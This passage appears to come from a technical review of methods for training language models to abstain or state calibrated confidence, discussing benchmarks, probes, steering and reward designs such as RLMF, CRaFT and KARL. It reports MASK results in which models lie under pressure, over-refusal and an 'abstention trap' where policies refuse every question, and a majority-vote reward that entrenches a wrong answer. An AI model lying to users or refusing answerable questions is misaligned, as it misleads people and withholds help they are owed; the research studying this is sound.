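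None of these quantities is in the model's hidden states or in the spread of its samples. A confidence of 70% may be enough to name a film's director but not to recommend a drug dose. When a trainer trains one threshold into the weights, the user learns from "I don't know" only that the model's confidence fell below a number the trainer chose. With a threshold of 0.75, a model with a 70% chance of being right about Willenborg's birthplace answers "I don't know", although "probably Miami" would describe its state better.

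Evaluation measures also include a threshold, often an unstated one. The accuracy-engagement distance, for example, fixes how many lost answers offset one avoided mistake. *Alignment for Honesty* proposes two scores that compare a model before and after training. The over-conservativeness score is how often the trained model abstains on questions the original model answered correctly. The prudence score is how often it abstains on questions neither version answered correctly. The honesty score averages prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that always abstains, never abstains, or abstains at random scores 50%, so abstaining more often doesn't by itself raise the score.

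The score gives known and unknown questions equal weight as groups, however many questions are in each, so the confidence threshold for abstaining depends on the original model. If *K* questions are known and *U* unknown, abstaining on a question with a chance *p* of being known raises the score when (1 − *p*)/*U* exceeds *p*/*K*, or equivalently when *p* is below *K*/(*K* + *U*), which is roughly the model's original accuracy. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, the threshold would be about 0.74 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on a harder set of real search queries, though nothing suggests that mistakes on TriviaQA are more harmful.

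With these scores, the team found that the way a trainer uses ten marked samples matters a good deal. These are the TriviaQA results for Llama 2-Chat 13B, in percent:

| Training | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Abstain if no sample is right | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
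| Same rule, with confidence in words before answers | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| One training example per sample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

The last method replaces each wrong sample with "I don't know" and keeps each correct one, so a question answered correctly nine times in ten appears nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know". It has the best honesty score but loses almost 5 points of accuracy.

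### What an honesty score measures

Despite its name, that honesty score compares the model's behaviour with the answer key. A model that is confident in a false answer lowers its prudence score by stating it, and a model that is unsure of a true answer counts as over-conservative if it abstains where the original model was right. The paper acknowledges using correctness as a stand-in for knowledge, on the grounds that a wrong answer to a general trivia question is more likely to be invented than learned. That assumption is reasonable for errors that vary between samples but not for errors that repeat every time.

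*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by having it write publicity for a client. Neutral prompts then ask for the fact directly, three times, with two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers are consistent, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief. It scores honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

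The ten listed models lied in 27% to 63% of the 1,500 cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can infer little about current systems from these rates. The opposite correlations are still good evidence that training for knowledge doesn't also make models honest.

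MASK is a poor test of abstention training, however. Ren and colleagues don't count evasion as lying, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every pressure prompt would get a perfect honesty score. They also don't count a case as a lie if the model's answers to neutral prompts conflict, which happens when it invents a different answer each time. Because the benchmark only detects a model contradicting its own consistent answer, it misses most hallucinations on obscure facts, where the model has no such answer.

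Faithful calibration is closer to the honesty penalty. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual formula for a response of *L* sentences:

*F* = 1 − (1/*L*) Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain a sentence sounds to a reader, from 0 to 1, and internal confidence is usually measured by how much the model's sampled answers agree. *F* scores how closely the two match. A measure called cMFG averages *F* within levels of internal confidence, so that a model can't score well just because it is confident about most questions. If confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that always sounded certain would average 0.5, and one that always sounded half-certain would average 0.75 without ever adjusting its wording to its confidence.

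The measures treat the two hard cases as follows:

| Measure | States a falsehood it is sure of | Hedges or abstains on a truth it is unsure of |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence and over-conservativeness | Loses prudence | Over-conservative if it abstains where the original was right |
| MASK | Honest but inaccurate | No lie |
| Faithful calibration | Full marks for a certain tone | Full marks for a hedge that matches its confidence |
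| Squared error against the truth | Large penalty | Moderate penalty |

According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most calibration research compares confidence with correctness, rather than stated confidence with internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports evidence that the two kinds of calibration diverge. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adds to the confusion by using "faithfulness" for a comparison with the actual outcome, so the word can refer to either target.

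### Two methods that train for honesty

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) trains for honesty in the most literal way, by teaching a model to state its internal confidence. The model answers a multiple-choice question and gives its confidence as a percentage. The method treats the probability of the answer's letter as the model's internal confidence, and creates a copy of the response with that number in place of the stated one. DPO then trains the model to prefer the copy to the original, whether or not the answer is right.

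They tried this on three open models and four sets of questions. The gap is the average distance between stated and internal confidence, in percentage points:

| Model | Gap | Rank correlation | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 → 5 | 0.34 → 0.42 | 59.7% → 60.9% | 72.4% → 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39 → 44 | 0.28 → 0.23 | 29.7% → 37.8% | 39.9% → 49.8% |
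| Mistral 7B | 23 → 49 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 32.8% → 21.0% | 55.9% → 48.9% |

The method brought stated confidence closer to internal probability only with Gemma. Even there, both measures already lay mostly between 90% and 100%, and the researchers suspect that the model partly learned to state high numbers. For Mistral and Llama, the gap between the two grew but varied less from question to question, which suggests that training shifted the stated numbers as a group instead of tying each one to its probability. Accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others, which can happen when the preferred responses include wrong answers and training doesn't push the model to correct them. The researchers add that matching stated confidence to internal probability helps users most if the internal probability is the better calibrated of the two.

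Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had much better results with RLMF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The policy writes a confidence after every sentence, and the main reward is for closely matching its internal confidence, measured by agreement among samples. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, calibration against the truth, and format, so the training doesn't aim at honesty alone.

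RLMF also asks the policy to predict how faithful its own confidences are. If three of its four sentences have a stated confidence close enough to the internal one, its actual faithfulness is 0.75. The self-judgement score is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted − actual)²

A prediction of 0.75 gives *Z* = 1, and a prediction of 0.25 gives *Z* = 0.75. When a reply is more faithful than the average of its group, the trainer multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*, which is 2 or 1.75 in these examples. Faithful replies with accurate self-judgement therefore get the most reinforcement.

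Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about obscure entities and tested on ten datasets. Faithfulness is a refined version of cMFG, and the Brier score measures how far the internal confidence is from the actual outcome, so lower is better:

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Same rewards, no self-judgement | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
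| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Same rewards, no self-judgement | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The reported gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning is Qwen's rise from 0.51 to 0.83. Self-judgement may not explain all of this gain, because the multiplier also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards. In Llama, adding self-judgement made the model's stated confidence more faithful to its internal confidence, but that internal confidence became a worse guide to the truth. Liu and colleagues regard some trade-off between honesty and accuracy as inherent, and say that which one to prioritise depends on the application.

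### Which target should come first

The case for honesty is that abstaining to avoid errors also withholds many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 has to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring errors down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of the range they find in the literature, it still loses about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Hedging avoids this loss because the user still gets the answer. If a model is 60% sure of each of 1,000 answers and its confidence is well calibrated, abstaining withholds about 600 correct answers. Adding "I think so, but I'm not certain" lets the user see them, along with about 400 errors that the user has reason to check. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who isn't always right but distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a guess.

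They also argue that honesty is more achievable than accuracy. The system contains all the information needed to check whether a model's words match its internal state, but introspection can't guarantee that those words match the world. A model with search tools can also use its awareness of doubt to decide when to look something up.

Much of this depends on counting only confident errors as hallucinations. Under that definition, hedging a false answer lowers the hallucination rate without making any answer more accurate. Hedges also help only if users discount the hedged answers correctly, and a program that acts on an answer may ignore the hedge altogether. Liu and colleagues measured Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger Google model, at 0.70 for faithfulness and 78% for accuracy. The trained Llama scored 0.84 and 41%, but many users would prefer Gemini because people generally ask questions to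 get facts.

Supporters of training for accuracy can also cite evidence from hidden states. Tan and colleagues' probe detected many of the errors that a model repeats every time, even though truth probes transfer poorly, which supports Yona and colleagues' doubt that models contain a general representation of truth. A model trained to report agreement among its answers would state those repeated errors with full confidence while its hidden states contained evidence against them, so it would be honest about only one of its internal signals.

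Accuracy is the better target for abstention, because the decision rule depends on the probability that the answer is right. Honesty matters more when the model answers and a person must decide how much to trust what it says. A trainer who has some answers labeled right or wrong can pursue both targets by calibrating the internal signal before teaching the model to state it, and can leave the choice of *t* to the developer who knows how serious mistakes are. The model will still mislead its user if it is confident in a false answer and nothing in its internal state indicates doubt. Only information from outside the model can correct that error.

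## Whether the trained words report the internal signal

An "I don't know" is a faithful report only if the internal state it describes caused the model to write it. Training can make a model's words match an internal signal without creating that causal link. Suppose a model learns to write "I don't know" when a question is about film awards in the 1960s, a topic it usually gets wrong. A correctness probe would also give these questions low scores. The abstentions would then match the signal and pick out likely errors, even though the model might only be responding to the decade in the question.

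Evidence about a trained model's words can support three different claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The words correlate with the signal | Measure both on the same questions | They rise and fall together, even among questions of similar difficulty |
| The words predict correctness | Compare the words with an answer key | Low confidence and abstentions fall mostly on questions the model gets wrong |
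| The signal causes the words | Change the internal state and leave the text alone | The words follow the signal, and similar changes elsewhere have no such effect |

RLMF rewards a model for stating a confidence close to the agreement among its samples, so a high score on that measure is evidence that the two are correlated. Cacioli's control with shuffled targets showed that the percentages a model learns to state depend on the question, but the model could get them from the question's topic as easily as from its own internal state.

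### What a trained estimate tracks

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn when they train to predict their own accuracy. Before answering each multiple-choice question on science, medicine or arithmetic, ten open models estimated the probability they would give to the correct option. The test questions came from categories absent from the training data. The average correlation between the models' stated estimates and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

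However, the 0.73 is for estimates read from a linear layer on the final hidden state, not for anything the models wrote. The LoRA weights used with that layer leave the network unable to answer questions. The rise from 0.04 therefore reflects both the training and the switch from written estimates to a direct readout. It shows that a network can learn to estimate the original model's accuracy, much as Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) did, but not that a model can learn to state that estimate in words.

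The more informative result is what the estimate tracks. Yax and colleagues compared it with accuracy and with output consistency, which they define for a question with *M* options as

consistency = 1 − *H* / ln *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. If a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others, its accuracy on that question is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. An estimate that follows consistency would be high here, and one that follows accuracy would be close to zero.

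For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained estimate correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often high on questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. On arithmetic, the estimate correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic test category lies between easier and harder categories in the training data, whereas a medical or scientific test category such as ophthalmology is a separate topic. In support of this explanation, models trained on arithmetic gave estimates that tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Likewise, the further an individual question was from the training data, the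 closer the estimate came to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. It remained when the researchers moved the linear layer to the middle of the network, while accuracy tracking largely disappeared. The estimate therefore isn't just copying the output probabilities from the last layer. They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge because it reflects how concentrated the model's own beliefs are. Accuracy tracking is more like the knowledge of an outside observer who has seen which topics the model does well on.

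This complicates abstention training because the estimate predicts correctness best near the training questions, where it may only be a record of the model's results by topic. On questions less like the training ones, it reflects the model's own state but gives high scores to errors the model repeats every time. A developer who tests only familiar topics can't learn which kind of estimate the model will use elsewhere. The experiment also didn't change any internal state, so it doesn't show whether consistency causes the estimate or only correlates with it.

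### Training the words on a probe's output

Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers in which a probe's estimates replaced the model's own confidence numbers. In a control experiment that used similar answers but kept the original numbers, the fine-tuned model remained nearly as badly calibrated as before. Training on the probe's estimates therefore caused the improvement, but this doesn't establish what determines the number the trained model gives when it answers a new question.

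The trained model may not read the same signal as the probe, for two reasons. First, the probe reads the hidden states of a reasoning model, while the fine-tuning starts from the base model of the same family, so the targets are computed from another network's states. Second, the targets barely differ between answers to the same question. For Qwen3-14B, the estimates for individual answers correlated at 0.987 with the average estimate for their question, so the trained model could learn most of the targets by recognising kinds of question.

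Xi and colleagues also used a second language model to discard examples in which the reasoning sounded more or less certain than the new confidence number, so the trained model's reasoning and final confidence agree. That helps readers, but the agreement doesn't show that either reflects the hidden state.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examines a model's hidden states after confidence training. The training used a reward equivalent to RLCR's, after which the model gave much lower confidence to its wrong answers. The researchers applied a logit lens to the hidden state at the token where the model writes its confidence. A logit lens converts an intermediate state into token probabilities as if that state came from the last layer. They grouped the predicted digits into low, middle and high confidence.

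Finding the confidence level in the model's state at that token is weak evidence that the model reports its internal signal faithfully. The model is about to write the number there, so the state has to encode it wherever it came from. To trace the number back to an earlier signal, researchers have to alter the earlier states and see whether the number changes.

### Changing the state and watching the words

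*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the most thorough interventions. The study mainly used Gemma 3 27B, without training it to state its confidence. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's own answer and a line break, followed by instructions to choose a confidence level. The model wrote its choice after a final colon.

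They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked for it or has already stored it after the answer. A token's state can't depend on later tokens, so the state at the line break contains no trace of the request for confidence. If changing that state changes the stated confidence, the model must have evaluated its answer before the request. They tried five kinds of change:

| Intervention at the line break | Effect on stated confidence |
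|---|---|
| Steering: add a vector that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases | Rises or falls with the vector, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 |
| Patching: remove the answer's content, then restore the line break's original state at one layer | Partly recovers |
| Noising: replace the state with an average over many questions | Partly disrupted |
| Swapping: insert the state from another question | Moves towards the other question's confidence |
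| Blocking: stop the final colon from reading the line break | Rating changes in up to about 21% of cases, against about 10% for a control |

The swaps of internal states are especially convincing evidence because the visible question and answer stay the same. Inserting a low-confidence state into a high-confidence case lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Both effects were larger than the disruption caused by swapping states between two questions with similar confidence, so the inserted state carried information about confidence and not just unfamiliar content.

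Kumaran and colleagues also made changes at the token just after the line break, and these had no effect, even though probes could read both correctness and stated confidence from that token. This is direct evidence that a model can contain a readable signal at a place that doesn't influence its words.

In further blocking experiments, preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20% of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 22 to 28. Preventing the colon from reading the line break had its effect later, at layers 30 to 36. Preventing the colon from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it has to state its confidence.

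The stored evaluation contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the layer 40 state at the line break explained 38%. Steering, patching and noising at the token from which the model generates its answer had no effect on the confidence it later stated.

These results come close to showing that the trained words faithfully report an internal evaluation, but that evaluation is only a moderate guide to whether the answer is right. The steering vectors came from cases sorted by stated confidence, not by correctness. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting correctness, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

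The information may also take more than one path. Blocking the colon's access to the line break worked only with a short prompt, because in the original prompt the information could travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them. The main pattern recurred in Qwen 2.5 7B and on other question sets. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, patching and swapping again pointed to the line break, but noising it had little effect, apparently because the reasoning contained other copies of the same information.

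Timing is a further difficulty for abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation that forms after the answer, but a model that replaces its answer with "I don't know" has to decide earlier. It could use this mechanism if it first drafted an answer while reasoning. A model that abstains immediately needs a signal available at the end of the question, and tests at the line break don't measure that signal.

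### Correctness and stated confidence as separate directions

A model's stated confidence can match the internal state that produces it but not the state that predicts correctness, if the two states differ. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether they differ in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked only how confident it was that it could. They fitted a linear probe to the states from the first prompt to predict how often the model was right in 50 attempts, and another to the states from the second prompt to predict its stated confidence.

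In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 at every layer. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way. A cosine of 0 means they are at right angles, in which case moving a state along one vector doesn't change the other probe's output.

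Miao and Ungar conclude that models represent how likely they are to be right separately from how confident they will claim to be. The nearly perpendicular directions for these two quantities are, on their own, weaker evidence than they look, because two random vectors with thousands of numbers each are nearly always close to perpendicular, and later layers could still compute a stated confidence from the correctness direction. When Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each quantity instead of one, the two sets were also about as far apart as random sets.

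A different way of finding the directions gave a different result. Miao and Ungar subtracted the model's average internal state in low-confidence cases from its average state in high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between these two differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. The relationship depends on the prompt and the method, so developers can't assume that the two signals are always unrelated.

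Miao and Ungar tested whether the direction for stated confidence has a causal effect on the confidence a model states. To construct the direction, they asked the same question with eleven different notes encouraging high or low confidence, then averaged the difference between the resulting states. Because each comparison involves a single question, difficulty can't explain the difference. Adding the direction to Llama's states on maths problems raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. Qwen's confidence on TruthfulQA moved much less, between 53% and 64%.

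They then used the correctness probe to decide how far to steer. The program reads the probe's estimate for a question, looks up the steering strength that usually produces that confidence, and applies it while the model writes its number. If the estimate for Llama on a maths problem is 29%, for example, the required strength is about −0.5. The calibration errors on maths problems were:

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
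|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures imply a range of about 3.4 to 10.6 times. They also average 50 stated confidences for each question, so a user who sees a single reply would get a noisier number.

In this system, the correctness signal affects the words because an outside program reads the probe and pushes the model towards the matching number. The model hasn't learned to make that connection itself, and the link disappears when the program is switched off. The experiment shows that stated confidence can be controlled and that the correctness signal is a useful target for it. To test whether a model already connects the signal to its stated confidence, researchers would have to push along the correctness direction and see whether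 the stated confidence changes too.

Miao and Ungar's results also illustrate why interventions need to affect only the signal being tested. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, steering the confidence also reduced its accuracy. If an intervention makes the answer worse, the model may express more doubt for reasons unrelated to that signal.

### A readable error that the words ignore

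A probe can detect something relevant to an answer without detecting whether the answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly changed the result of an earlier step. A step that should give 60 might give 61 or have the wrong unit. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

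Linear probes distinguished altered contexts from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and above 0.91 on types of error absent from the probes' training data. The models' words reflected almost none of this distinction. Without extended reasoning, none of the models hedged in any of its 258 replies. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the models used only two values, and the error rate was about the same for both.

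The probes, however, couldn't predict which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. Their AUROC for failure on those problems was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level. A model trained to report this signal perfectly would give a causally faithful account of an error in its context, but a user couldn't tell from that account whether the error had made the final answer wrong.

One intervention supports this distinction. When a probe detected an altered step, the researchers had the model regenerate that step from the preceding ones. The probe then detected an error in only 32% to 39% of cases, down from nearly all, but accuracy did not improve correspondingly. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the models encode the error, not that the encoding causes wrong answers. The problems were also hard for these models. Even when the context was correct, they solved only 23%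 to 31% without extended reasoning.

### Reasons that appear only after the reasoning

A model may explain its decision, for example by saying that it can't recall a person's birthplace. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied explanations for a related decision, whether an assistant following a conversation should speak or stay silent. Staying silent is a form of abstention, but the assistant is judging whether a contribution would help, not whether it knows a fact.

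They compared the reason that Qwen3-8B gave with the reason that a probe read from its hidden states. There were five possible reasons, including correcting a fact and supplying data. The most revealing cases were those in which the model's stated reason differed from the true one in the dataset. The table shows how often the probe agreed with each:

| Model | Before reasoning: true reason | Before: stated reason | After reasoning: true reason | After: stated reason |
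|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 26% | 20% | 40% |
| Trained for correct decisions | 20% | 51% | 14% | 51% |
| Also rewarded for depending on its reasoning | 37% | 29% | 20% | 39% |

In the original model and the one with the extra reward, the stated reason matched the probe better only after the model had written its reasoning. By then, the hidden state reflects the explanation in the text, so the probe may only be detecting that explanation. In the model trained only for correct decisions, the match was just as high before reasoning, but with 84 cases the difference between stated and true reasons was not statistically reliable. The labels are also uncertain, because two people sorting the stated reasons independently chose the same category only 38% of the time.

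The reasoning had some influence on the original model's decisions. Cutting it off halfway changed 28% of them, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40%. Much of the change therefore came from disturbing the format, so the 28% does not show that the missing half was essential. The retained half of the real reasoning accounts for the difference of about 12.6 percentage points.

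Mendi and Bent also tried to train for this kind of dependence. They gave correct decisions a 30% bonus if the model decided differently with its full reasoning than with the reasoning cut short. Across three training runs, the difference between filler and half the reasoning was 6 to 11 points, no better than in the original model. A model can earn the bonus by becoming more responsive to whether any reasoning is present, without using its content more. Abstention training with a similar reward would need the filler comparison in the reward as well as the evaluation.

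### A test for a faithful "I don't know"

A convincing test would change the correctness signal at the end of the question, before the model has written any doubt. Suppose a trained model says "I don't know" when asked where Blaine Willenborg was born. Raising the signal without changing the question should make the model attempt an answer. Lowering the signal on a question that the model normally answers should produce "I don't know". The effect should be stronger in the trained model than in the original, because the training is supposed to have connected the signal to the model's answers.

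A vector that separates refusals from answers will produce refusals even if it has nothing to do with knowledge. Kazei's refusal vector produced them in most cases, at least in the opening words, while the correctness vector had almost no effect. The researcher therefore has to define the signal from correctness or agreement among samples, without using the abstentions it is supposed to explain.

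Several controls would rule out simpler explanations. Adding vectors of the same size in random directions should affect abstention much less, as should making changes at neighbouring tokens. Copying in the internal state from another question on which the model abstains should leave the abstention in place, while copying it from a question the model can answer should make abstention less likely. If the researcher then requires an answer, it should be about as accurate as before, which would suggest that the intervention changed the model's report and not its knowledge. A copy of the model trained on shuffled abstention labels should not show the same link between the internal signal and abstention.

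The evidence for R-Tuning, semantic-entropy fine-tuning, RLKF, GeoDe, TruthRL and FISCORE consists of counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These counts can show that a method makes "I don't know" a better predictor of error, but not that an internal signal causes the model to say it. RLMF adds evidence that stated confidence correlates with agreement among samples, but this correlation doesn't pass the causal test either.

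Kumaran and colleagues still provide the strongest positive evidence, but it concerns stated confidence in models without abstention training. They also cite a companion paper with a broader claim in its title, *Causal Evidence That Language Models Use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Xi and colleagues cite another finding by Kumaran, that stated confidence predicts whether a model will answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. A model's "I don't know" could therefore accurately report its tendency to abstain but still be a poor guide to whether it knows the answer.

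## How training changes the signal it relies on

A signal can be a good predictor of correctness before training but stop predicting it once it is used for training. Labels that record which questions the original model answers correctly can go out of date, because fine-tuning changes which ones it gets right. If training rewards agreement among the model's sampled answers, agreement can rise without accuracy improving. If training favours outputs that a probe scores highly, these will include some that the probe overrates.

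### Labels that go out of date

Fine-tuning can make a model better or worse at answering questions, and Gemma's accuracy fell in Cacioli's experiment. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call it dynamic conflict when a model becomes able, during fine-tuning, to answer a question still labeled as unknown. They consider this one of two main causes of over-refusal, along with static conflict, where questions with very similar hidden states get opposite labels.

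The researchers use rehearsal training to find labels likely to go out of date. They fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and confidently. The model should learn no new facts from these questions, so any shifts in its other answers should come from fine-tuning alone. They then compare the model's correctness on every training question before and after this fine-tuning. Correctness is the probability the model gives to the right option for multiple-choice questions, and the share of ten samples that match the answer key for open questions.

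With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 5,175 of 14,042 MMLU questions started with correctness below 0.5, and rehearsal raised it on 69% of them. Any rise counts, even one from 0.10 to 0.12, so the model didn't necessarily learn to answer these questions. Correctness rose on only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above. Rehearsal may therefore have just made the model's probabilities less extreme, raising low values and lowering high ones without adding knowledge. On TriviaQA, correctness rose on only 12% of the questions that started below 0.5, so the MMLU figure may greatly overstate how many labels go out of date.

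Their method, CRaFT, drops any question with low correctness unless rehearsal lowered it further. From the rest, it picks the questions with the least certain answers as examples of abstention. Its examples of answering are questions with high correctness and the most certain answers. The original model then trains on four abstentions for every answer. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent of all questions:

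| Training | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Labels from correctness alone | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| CRaFT without rehearsal | 57.5 | 15.3 | 49.1 | 18.0 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce over-refusal, but it leaves fewer right answers, as well as fewer wrong ones, than labelling by correctness alone. Rehearsal lowers both numbers further. On MMLU it removes more wrong answers (5.7 points) than right ones (4.2 points), but it still makes the model more cautious.

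Zhu and colleagues rank CRaFT first because of how they score it. If the original model gets a share *R*₀ right and *W*₀ wrong, and the trained model gets *R* right and *W* wrong, their truthful helpfulness score is

THS = *R* − *W* · (*R*₀ / *W*₀)

For Llama on MMLU, each wrong answer cancels about two right ones, and CRaFT scores 34.0 against 20.4 for the other method. If each wrong answer cancelled only one right answer, the scores would be nearly equal, at 43.7 and 42.3. As with the honesty score in *Alignment for Honesty*, the penalty for a mistake depends on how accurate the original model was, not on how much harm the mistake does.

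### Updating the labels during training

*KARL* avoids out-of-date labels by estimating what the policy knows each time it attempts a question. The policy writes eight responses, and a larger Llama model marks the answers against the key. The rewards depend on whether any of the eight is right:

| Group of eight responses | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
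| None is right | – | −1 | +1 |

This counts a question as known very easily. If the policy has a 20% chance of answering correctly, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time, and abstaining then earns the same reward as a wrong answer. Suppose the other seven responses all attempt an answer and each has a chance *p* of being right. An abstention then has an expected reward of 2(1 − *p*)⁷ − 1, and an attempt has 2*p* − 1. Attempting is better once *p* exceeds about 20%, compared with 50% under TruthRL's rewards. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figure, but KARL clearly encourages more guessing than TruthRL.

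Updating the labels doesn't by itself prevent what the paper calls the abstention trap. Early in training, groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions push the policy towards abstaining. With TruthRL's fixed rewards and batches of 64 questions, the policy soon abstained on every question. All eight responses to each question then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped.

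KARL therefore trains in two stages of equal length. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A group without a right answer then has no effect on the policy, so it can't push the policy towards abstaining. The other half use the rewards in the table, which keeps some abstentions in the policy's repertoire. In the second stage, all questions use the rewards in the table, and many of the remaining errors become abstentions. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQ, in percent:

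| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| KARL, first stage throughout | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| KARL, second stage throughout | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

When the researchers used the simpler reward for every question in the first stage, the policy stopped abstaining altogether. It didn't recover in the second stage, because it never produced an abstention for the trainer to reward. The training set also needs enough hard questions. After training on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the policy abstained on only 0.5% of the NQ test questions and got 51% wrong.

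KARL answers 13% more of the questions than TruthRL and gets 60% of those extra answers right. The extra answers are worth having if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, only 43% of the extra answers were right. KARL still beat TruthRL by 51.3 to 26.0 on the paper's main measure, Xu and colleagues' reliability score, but that score gives its largest bonus for answering exactly half of the questions, and the Qwen policy answered 50.5%.

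KARL still needs an answer key for every training question. Without one, a trainer could update the labels based on how much the eight responses agree, but then the policy's own behaviour would determine the labels it is trained on.

### When agreement stops indicating correctness

Take the singer's birthplace once more, with seven samples of Lisbon, two of Porto and one of Madrid, and suppose the right answer is Porto. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to every answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. Under GRPO, each Lisbon answer has an advantage of 0.65 and each of the others −1.53. Repeated updates can make Lisbon more likely until all ten samples agree:

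| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon, Porto, Madrid | 7, 2, 1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Average reward | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0 |
| Samples that are right | 20% | 0% |

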